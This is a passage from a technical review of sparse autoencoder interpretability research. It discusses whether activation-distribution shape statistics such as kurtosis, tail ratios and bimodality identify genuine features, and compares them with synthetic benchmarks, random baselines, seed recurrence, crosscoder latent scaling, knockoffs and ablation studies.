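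The most direct link between tail weight and genuineness comes from an older study of neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. They called a neuron universal if, relative to a random baseline, its activations over 100 million tokens closely matched those of some neuron in each of the other models. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. These neurons typically had very high skew and kurtosis, while the others usually had skew and excess kurtosis near 0, like a Gaussian.

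These statistics describe pre-activations, so the heavy tails were not created by a cut-off or selected by an SAE. But the matching used ordinary correlations, which depend heavily on extreme values. Two neurons that activate very strongly on a few of the same tokens can match well even if their activations differ on all the others, so the method favours neurons with heavy tails.

The finding also doesn't imply that most heavy-tailed neurons are universal. Universal neurons are so rare that even if 90% of them were in the top tenth by kurtosis, they would make up only about 11% of that tenth. Some universal neurons track a token's position in the text, and there is no particular reason to expect those neurons to have heavy tails.

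### Outlier tokens and more robust measures

Kurtosis is also sensitive to single outliers. Moving one of a million Gaussian values out to 100 standard deviations raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 98, because that value's fourth power is 100 million, which adds 100 to the average fourth power. One token can therefore give a component a higher excess kurtosis than most of those that Liu and Han's annotators labelled.

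Language models produce such outliers, known as massive activations, often at the start of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that bypass these activations in eight language models. With the bypass, interpretability scores for the 100 most important latents in each SAE rose clearly in five models, rose slightly in one, and fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of evaluating models and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the pair swapped roles (0.5 is chance). Outlier tokens can therefore affect interpretability scores as well as kurtosis, and the direction of the effect depends on the model.

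Scaling every vector to length one, as Liu and Han did, removes the outliers' extra length, but they still point in nearly the same direction. Suppose one token in 1,000 is an outlier and the rest spread evenly over 768 dimensions. After scaling, the outliers lie about 28 standard deviations out along their shared direction, which gives it an excess kurtosis of about 190. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to it and stay close to Gaussian. Outliers could therefore widen the gap between random and learned directions even after scaling.

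Quantiles are less sensitive to extreme values. One simple measure of the right tail is

T = (99.99th percentile − median) / (75th percentile − median)

which is 5.5 for a Gaussian. It doesn't matter how far out the most extreme 0.01% of tokens are. The calculated values below show how T compares with kurtosis when the background is Gaussian.

| Distribution of projections | Excess kurtosis | T |
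|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 5.5 |
| Gaussian with one token in a million at 100 standard deviations | 98 | 5.5 |
| On/off feature, p = 0.001, strength 5 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Exponential strength, p = 0.001, mean 5 | 13.6 | 17.2 |
| On/off feature, p = 0.00001, strength 20 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Kurtosis is far higher for the single outlier than for any feature in the table, while T is unaffected by the outlier and detects both features present on one token in 1,000. Unlike kurtosis, T also measures only the side of the distribution where the feature should be. It has to be computed from projections or pre-activations, because the median and 75th percentile of an SAE latent's activations are usually both zero.

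T misses the last feature, even though it is very strong and easy to separate from the background, because the feature occurs on fewer tokens than T ignores. A higher percentile would detect it but also let in more outliers. No statistic based only on activation values can distinguish ten outlier tokens from a feature that occurs on ten tokens. It helps to calculate T at several percentiles, leave out the first token of each text, and check how many different documents contribute to the tail.

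## Experiments with known or randomised features

To find out how often a shape test is wrong, we need known features that it should accept and known artifacts that it should reject. Interpretability scores can't validate the test, because a latent that is easy to describe may still be an artifact. Researchers have created cases with known answers by generating data from features they chose, fixing part of an SAE at random values, and randomising the network under study. They have also deleted the directions of a group of latents to see whether similar latents come back.

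None of these experiments appears to report histograms or moments of the latents' activations. The shapes described below therefore come from calculation, not measurement.

### Data built from chosen features

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, made an early comparison between sparse data and controls. They chose 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions and generated each vector as a sum of a few of them, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also built three controls without this structure:

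- Gaussian noise.
- Heavy-tailed noise, made by giving Gaussian vectors new lengths from a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails.
- Vectors whose coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, like the corners of a cube.

They then fitted a sparse dictionary to each dataset and measured how sparse the result was. Their best measures were based on the average total activation divided by the average largest activation, which roughly counts the active features. These measures separated the sparse data from all three controls, but counting nonzero activations did not reliably separate it from the heavy-tailed noise. By their best measures, the token embeddings of several language models (the vectors that represent tokens before any processing) were much sparser than Gaussian noise.

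These measures score a whole dictionary. Shape tests on single directions would do worse on the same data. With ten features active on average, the strongest activations of a true feature lie about 8.8 background standard deviations out, but weaker activations fill the gap between them and the background, so no true feature has a second mode. The excess kurtosis along a true feature's direction is about 7.5. In the heavy-tailed control, a sample of 16,384 vectors (the number Deng and colleagues used) has an average excess kurtosis of around 8,000 in every direction, so ranking directions by kurtosis would put this noise far above the true features. Scaling every vector to length one, as Liu and Han did with language-model activations, would prevent this.

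Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents. Feature strengths followed a log-normal distribution with a median of 1. They counted a feature as recovered if any decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

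When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.) These three still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. When firing rates varied widely, all four explained about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

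A test for a second mode would have rejected every true feature, including those TopK recovered. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a strength of about √(100/20), or 2.2 background standard deviations. In the dataset with equal firing rates, a feature would need a strength of about 4.2 to produce a second mode. In the other dataset, even the most common features would need about 3.5.

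Kurtosis would do better here. Korznikov and colleagues give the log-normal distribution a spread of 0.25. If that is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the excess kurtosis at equal firing rates is about 0.36 along a true feature's direction, 0.27 along a direction halfway between two perpendicular features, and 0.19 along a random direction. These differences are small, but a million samples would be enough to estimate each value to within about 0.005.

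*SynthSAEBench* has more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Firing rates range from 40% down to one in 2,000, and some features can fire only when a more general "parent" feature does. The benchmark scores recovery in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. It measures whether the directions are right.
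- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. It measures whether the latent fires on the right samples.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs did not capture.

Activation vectors in this benchmark have an average length of 28, which gives a background standard deviation of about 1 in each direction. Average feature strength falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. The table compares the calculated shapes of projections onto true features in the three datasets.

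| Data | Firing rate | Mean strength in background standard deviations | Second mode? | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, ten active features | 1% | 4.4 | No | 7.5 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal firing rates | 0.6% | 2.2 | No | 0.4 |
| *SynthSAEBench*, most common feature | 40% | 5 | Yes | −1.3 |
| *SynthSAEBench*, rarest features | 0.05% | 4 | No | 0.5 |

All of these features are genuine by construction, but most have no second mode, and their kurtosis ranges from well below a Gaussian's to well above it. The choice of dataset would therefore heavily affect how well a shape test appears to work.

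### What variation in strength does to recovery

In one *SynthSAEBench* experiment, making feature strengths more variable raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE design. The paper suggests that high variance makes a feature's direction stand out more but makes its weak activations harder to tell from interference.

As with the earlier graded feature, making a feature's strength more variable makes the tail heavier but fills in the gap between off and on. A heavy tail seems to help an SAE find the right direction, while a gap helps it decide which samples contain the feature. The two shape signals may therefore predict different kinds of success, which a study could easily miss if it tested only one signal against one recovery score. SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC of any design when strengths were highly variable, perhaps because the penalty favours heavy tails.

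A researcher could use the benchmark to test shape statistics directly by training an SAE, calculating each latent's kurtosis and number of modes, and checking whether these predict the latent's similarity to a true feature. But firing rate could produce a misleading correlation, because common features are easier for an SAE to recover and, in this benchmark, are also more likely to have a second mode. The researcher would need to compare latents with similar firing rates.

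Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this kind of check on several existing benchmarks, using 35 SAEs trained on the same synthetic data. One benchmark measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier. At some settings, its scores correlated negatively with the SAEs' true quality. A measure therefore needs to be tested on known features, even when the argument for it is plausible.

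One of Chanin's controls shuffles the decoder columns of a trained SAE, so that each latent fires as before but adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The activation histograms don't change, because they depend only on the encoder. A shape test on activations or pre-activations therefore can't detect a fault in the decoder. MCC doesn't change either, because the dictionary still contains the same directions, but F1 should fall sharply if it matches latents to features by their decoder columns.

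Results on synthetic data may also not carry over to other settings. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores in the benchmark's own experiments, but the worst of four designs when Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their settings. TopK SAEs recovered features best in that rerun, as they had on Korznikov and colleagues' own data, but on real language-model activations they had no comparable advantage over versions with random parts.

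### Dictionaries with random parts

For real networks, whose true features are unknown, researchers can build SAEs that are unable to learn them properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- Frozen Decoder fixes every decoder column at a random direction and trains the encoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each column move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
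- Frozen Encoder fixes the encoder directions at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tasks besides reconstruction. The first is the usual interpretability scoring by a language model. The second, sparse probing, picks the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. The third, causal editing, swaps latent values between tokens, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

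The headline scores are close. The baselines reached 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. They reached 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
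| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Chanin also found that two single-run sparse probing scores on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03. The scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned true features, but they don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

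The baselines are also only partly random. Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder both have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires. A soft-frozen column can also keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any column. A feature with a strength of 10 background standard deviations would have a strength of 6 when projected onto a column with a similarity of 0.6, which is enough to produce a second mode at a firing rate of one in 1,000.

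The three baselines should therefore give different results on a shape test:

- With a frozen decoder, projections onto the decoder columns should look nearly Gaussian, like those onto other random directions. The pre-activations could still have a second mode or a heavy tail, because the encoder is free to find real structure. The test would give a different answer depending on which direction we plot.
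- With a soft-frozen decoder, both the pre-activations and the projections could pass.
- With a frozen encoder, the pre-activations are projections onto random directions, so most of them should fail.

Frozen Encoder is the best negative control for a shape test. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. With that many random encoder directions, the one closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. At a firing rate of one in 1,000, the feature would need a strength of more than 50 background standard deviations to produce a second mode along that direction. If many Frozen Encoder latents still passed, the test would be detecting something other than individual features, such as outlier tokens or groups of features that fire together.

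The same latents would easily pass a test based on the kurtosis of activations after the cut-off. With 160 active latents per token, the average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. At that rate, even pure Gaussian noise would have an excess kurtosis of around 470.

Frozen Encoder latents scored much lower than the others on interpretability, although about 30% of them scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The low scores fit the idea that directions with nearly Gaussian projections are hard to interpret, but the 30% suggests that a random direction can sometimes produce an understandable latent. Comparing the pre-activations of that 30% with those of the rest would be an easy way to test whether distribution shape explains the difference.

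### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared SAEs trained on several versions of each:

- The ordinary trained model.
- Models with random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. One version also had random token embeddings, while another kept the trained embeddings.
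- The model as it was before any training.
- A control in which the trained model received fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

They scored interpretability by giving a language model a latent's description and asking it whether marked tokens in a text matched the latent's activity. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smaller models, randomised networks scored lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

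Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed in token entropy, which is low for latents tied to a few token types. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks as latents came to depend more on context, but it stayed low in the randomised networks. Many of the randomised networks' latents responded to a single token, such as "small" or "tasks", which makes them easy to describe. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to interpret.

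A latent for a single token can also have a very clear second mode in a random network. Suppose every token type has a random embedding, all of about the same length, in a space of m dimensions. Projected onto the embedding of "tasks", every instance of "tasks" has a value equal to that length. Other tokens have values centred on zero, with a standard deviation √m times smaller. The separation is therefore

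d = √m

which is 64 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Heap and colleagues studied. If "tasks" makes up one token in 50,000, the distribution has an excess kurtosis of about 290. Later layers add other signals to the embedding and reduce the separation, but it starts more than ten times as large as a second mode requires.

The published examples are consistent with this but don't prove it. In one randomised network, the three strongest activations of the latent for "tasks" are 130, 129 and 128. But the strongest values in a large sample are often close together, even in a distribution with no second mode.

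Both shape signals could therefore be strong in a network that has learned nothing. Liu and Han measured kurtosis only in trained models, so their results don't show how much the heavy tails along SAE directions depend on training. Repeating the measurement on a randomised network would show this.

The purpose of a shape test determines whether it should pass these latents. A random network uses a direction to represent which token it received, so a latent for "tasks" meets the definition of a genuine feature. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. A shape test might correctly identify such features but could not show that the network learned them. Token entropy would help establish whether it did, although a low value doesn't prove that a latent is an artifact, since trained networks also have latents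 for single tokens.

The noise control should fail a shape test, at least in early layers, because its inputs are Gaussian in every direction. Like the interpretability scores, a shape test might then accept both trained and random networks and reject only the noise control.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the interpretable latents in random networks. One is that the input is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Multiplying the sum of features x = Σ fᵢwᵢ by a random matrix W gives

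Wx = Σ fᵢ(Wwᵢ)

A random linear layer changes each feature's direction but not its strength on any token, so the distribution of its strength stays the same, whether the feature is on/off or graded.

The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU, then trained SAEs on the outputs. The sparse data was much easier than the noise to reconstruct with few active latents before passing through the network, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. If the same process also creates heavy tails, a shape test could respond to structure that comes from the network's architecture rather than from the text or anything the network has learned.

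### Dense latents that fail to come back

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are useful for studying the opposite mistake, rejecting a genuine feature. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the existing dense latents from activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and retrained the SAE, few new dense latents formed. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents formed as before. They found the same pattern with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

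The control matches the number of latents removed, but probably not the amount of activity, since dense latents fire far more often. Still, dense latents clearly depend on something specific in the activations. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some latents respond to words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives.
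- Alphabet latents raise or lower the odds that the next token starts with a certain letter. They made up about a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25.
- Some latents affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. Deleting one pair of them made the model's predictions more confident.
- Context-binding latents seem to follow the current topic, so their meaning changes from one text to another.

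A test for rare, extreme activations would probably reject most of these dense latents. Suppose a latent's pre-activations follow a Gaussian centred on zero and a ReLU removes the negative half. The latent then fires on 50% of tokens, and its activations have an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 typically has an excess kurtosis in the hundreds or thousands, so ranking latents by kurtosis would put the dense ones at the bottom.

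Projections remove the effect of the cut-off, but many dense features would still fail. If a projection rises steadily with a token's position in the text, its values are spread evenly, apart from interference. An even spread has one flat hump and an excess kurtosis of −1.2. A feature for meaningful words could have two clear humps, because a word either belongs to the category or doesn't. But it would be on for a large share of tokens, so its excess kurtosis would probably be negative too. A test for heavy tails would therefore reject this feature, even though a test for a second mode could accept it.

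Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, including most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The SAE seems to split one variable between two latents, one for each side of zero, because activations can't be negative. Plotting either latent's activations shows only half of the variable's distribution, so it makes more sense to plot projections onto the shared line and count the pair as one candidate feature. In the opposite pair that Gao and colleagues found, by contrast, one latent seemed to be an artifact.

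The experiment doesn't show that every dense latent is a genuine feature. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the latents that represent something real might point in the wrong directions within the right subspace, because latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct that subspace equally well from many different sets of directions. The shape of the activation distribution would often be little help in telling these cases apart, since a mixture of many sparse features should look roughly Gaussian, and so could a genuine feature whose strength varies smoothly across all tokens.

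## Checks that do not use shape: recurrence and effect

Researchers can also check a latent without looking at its histogram. They can train another SAE and see whether the latent appears again, or delete the latent and measure how much the network's output changes. Other tests each detect one specific kind of error. All of these checks miss some problems, and the shape of a latent's activation distribution could reveal some of those.

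### Matches in a larger dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben compared each decoder direction with its closest match in a larger dictionary and found that the similarities cluster near 0.3 and 1. The six SAEs had between 256 and 8,192 latents and different random starting points, but all used the same 128 neurons of a very small language model.

Chance explains the lower cluster. Huben generated dictionaries of random vectors, and their similarities had almost the same distribution as those of the learned latents in this cluster. This is consistent with a rough calculation, in which the closest of 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.33. Latents in the lower cluster therefore seem to have no counterpart in the larger dictionary, and they usually had none in a different larger dictionary either. Huben suggested that they might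 be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful latents that the larger dictionary had missed, but had no evidence to show which.

More than 90% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were in the upper cluster, compared with fewer than 25% in the dictionary of 4,096. But the number of latents in that cluster still rose with dictionary size.

The two clusters describe similarities across a whole dictionary, so a latent in the upper cluster could have an activation distribution of any shape. None of the recurrence studies described here appears to compare the activation histograms of matched and unmatched latents. That comparison would be an easy way to test whether shape predicts recurrence, if the latents had similar firing rates.

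### Training again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. All nine received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

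Two of these SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. About 35% of the Pythia latents appeared in just one of the nine SAEs, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched no matter how many more SAEs were trained.

Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret, although shared latents scored better on average. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72, but the latent's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

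Genuine features can fail to recur across SAEs because a dictionary doesn't have room for them all. Suppose a network has 300,000 equally rare features and each SAE learns 100,000 of them at random. Two SAEs would share only a third of their latents, even though every latent is genuine. In line with this, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less overlap and that the rarest latents tended to appear in only one SAE. But many unmatched latents fired more often than shared ones, which a lack of room doesn't explain.

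Two SAEs may also find the same subspace but divide it differently. Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual latents often fail to recur, while the subspaces they span mostly do.

The 0.7 cut-off can also be too lenient. The earlier blend of Korean text and HTTP requests has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature, so it could count as a match for either. Shape could help, because rotating the blend to one of the two features moves its hump further out. When two matched latents differ noticeably in direction, the one whose hump is further out may be closer to a real feature.

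Whether the SAEs are independent also matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. Similar latents in two of those SAEs are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

### Why small dictionaries recur better

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found much more agreement when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

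Their explanation is the theorem described earlier about SAEs that are too small to hold every feature, which they call the recovery principle. For a well-trained SAE with m latents, it guarantees the recovery of any feature whose firing rate is at least

C × (total firing rate of all features less common than the m-th)

where C is a constant. Larger SAEs therefore recover a longer list of features, starting with the most common. Most latents in a small dictionary match common features, which every larger dictionary also finds. A large dictionary has many latents for rare features too, and two training runs may find different ones.

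This would explain why the proportion of shared latents falls as dictionaries grow while their number rises. Huben saw this pattern directly. Paulo and Belrose's figures also fit it, since 42% of 32,768 latents is about 13,800 and 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000. However, these SAEs came from different language models.

However, the theorem doesn't predict a figure as high as 70%. If firing rates fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features it guarantees grows only with the square root of m. The comparison is also easier than matching two SAEs of the same size, because a dictionary with 131,072 latents has 32 candidates for every latent in one with 4,096. Results for models that represent whole texts may not carry over to the activations of individual tokens.

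### Artifacts can recur too

A latent will recur across training runs whenever the data and the training objective together determine it, whether or not the network represents it. Two papers, one by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso and one by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, showed that blending correlated features lowers the reconstruction error when there are too few latents or too few active per token. This applies to every training run, so the same blends could appear each time.

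Changing the training data is a harder test, because features that often occur together in one dataset may not in another. Peng and colleagues found that between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different datasets. For principal components, the figure was never above 15% and was usually close to zero.

Their results also show that comparing directions can miss absorption. In one dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" had almost the same direction as its counterpart in the largest dictionary, but it fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab". A separate latent covered most of those words. This "ab" latent was a blend, with weights of 0.85 on the "ab" direction and 0.36 on the general "a" direction, and it would still pass a cut-off of 0.7.

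*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder columns but never fire on the same token, or perpendicular columns but always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. A recurrence check should therefore compare both the latents' decoder columns and their activations.

Some researchers treat agreement between runs as a measure of quality. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. The average similarity between SAEs from different runs closely followed their average similarity to the true features. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. (Random directions would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions.)

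On language-model activations, TopK SAEs from different runs had an average similarity of 0.80. This average is compatible with a low share of matched latents. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97, the rest would need to average only 0.68. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, the reverse of the ranking on artificial data. So the design that best recovers true features in a simulation doesn't always give the most repeatable results on a real network.

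### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A more targeted test checks for errors that a sparsity penalty is known to cause. It applies to crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two networks at once, such as a language model before and after fine-tuning. Each latent has one activation and a separate decoder column for each network. If the column for the original (base) model has zero length, the latent appears to be something fine-tuning added.

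Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. For each latent they calculated

Δ = ½ [1 + (length of chat column − length of base column) / (length of the longer column)]

which is 0 for a base-only latent, about 0.5 for a shared one and 1 for a chat-only one. With an L1 penalty, the histogram of Δ had three clear peaks, as if latents came in three natural kinds. But the penalty can create false chat-only latents in two ways.

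One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and s in the base model. As shown earlier, the L1 penalty sets strengths below λ/2 to zero. If s is small enough, the latent therefore looks chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept, and the base model's share ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together represent a concept that both models share. The L1 penalty depends on the total length of the columns, so it is the same for two separate latents as for one shared latent. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active latents, which favors using one shared latent over two separate ones.

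To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a latent with activation f and a chat column d of length one, they find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activation vectors h:

β = Σ f(x)(d·h(x)) / Σ f(x)²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it equally. Replacing h with the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals complete shrinkage, and replacing it with the reconstruction reveals latent decoupling.

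They ran the test on five pairs of models and counted a latent as a false positive if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | False positives with L1 | False positives with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
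| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | No candidates |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | No candidates |

A false positive here is a latent wrongly attributed to the fine-tuned model alone. It may still match a genuine concept that both models represent, so the 98.3% isn't the share of latents that are artifacts.

An intervention supported the test. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the candidates with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half, but ranking latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

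The three peaks are a reason for caution about any test based on modes, because a sparsity penalty can produce clear peaks without three natural kinds of latent. Shape could still add information to latent scaling, which uses only an average of the base model's projections. When the ratio is 0.5, a histogram could show whether the concept is half as strong in the base model, or equally strong but present on only half of the tokens.

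### Decoys and false discoveries

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs, the artificial decoys mentioned earlier, to limit the share of false discoveries. A latent's decoy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but adds no information about the label researchers want to predict.

The labels were positive and negative for 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE for Pythia-70M, made a decoy for each, and trained a classifier on all 1,024 variables. A latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight. If a latent is unrelated to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the latents with very negative scores give an estimate of how many very positive scores are due to chance. The method picks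 the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 latents. On average, no more than about 10% of latents selected in this way should be false discoveries.

That guarantee requires decoys with the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative and have a spike at zero. Matching the decoys to the shape of the latents' activations could make them more realistic and the error rate more reliable.

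Even with perfect decoys, the method would test whether a latent is related to sentiment, not whether it is genuine. A perfect latent for Arabic script would fail because it is unrelated to the sentiment of English film reviews, yet Enkhbayar describes the 75% of latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations. A genuine sentiment latent could also fail if other latents carry the same information, and an artifact that blends several sentiment-related features could pass.

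### Deleting a latent

Ablation is the most direct way to measure a latent's effect. Researchers set the latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, pass the result to the rest of the network, and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. If the network relies on a latent, it seems reasonable to expect the latent to recur in SAEs trained with different random seeds.

Delisle and Tan found the opposite in many models. They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and ranked the latents by ablation importance. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

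Massive activations are the cause. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. One latent along this direction v could represent the whole component. But so could two latents on either side of it,

v cos θ + u sin θ  and  v cos θ − u sin θ

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. If the component has strength s and each latent has an activation of s/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the reconstruction is exact. TopK doesn't penalise large activations, so it has no reason to favour the single latent, and each run can use a different u.

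Deleting one of the two latents upsets this balance. If cos²θ is 0.1, half of the component disappears and a stray vector of length 1.5s appears along u. The network's predictions get much worse, although the network may never have used u. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each important latent that was perpendicular to the first principal component. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole latent.

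The problem is limited to a small group of latents and is easy to correct. When latents whose squared cosine similarity with the component was 0.01 or more were excluded, between 77.5% and 96% of the 50 most important remaining latents recurred. The two Gemma models, where the component accounts for less of the variance, had high recurrence rates even before the exclusion.

An L1 penalty also helped. In the example above, the two latents have a total activation of 3.2s, while a single latent would have only s. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of latents partly aligned with the component also rose, from 65 to 1,307, so a high recurrence rate doesn't show that an SAE has found the simplest description.

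A shape test would probably also accept these seed-dependent latents. In the earlier example of outlier tokens in 768 dimensions, the outliers lay about 28 standard deviations out along their shared direction, even after scaling. Along a latent with a squared cosine similarity of 0.1 to that direction, they would still lie about 9 standard deviations out, enough to produce both a second mode and a heavy tail. Shape and ablation importance can therefore agree just because of the outlier tokens, so both should be measured without them.

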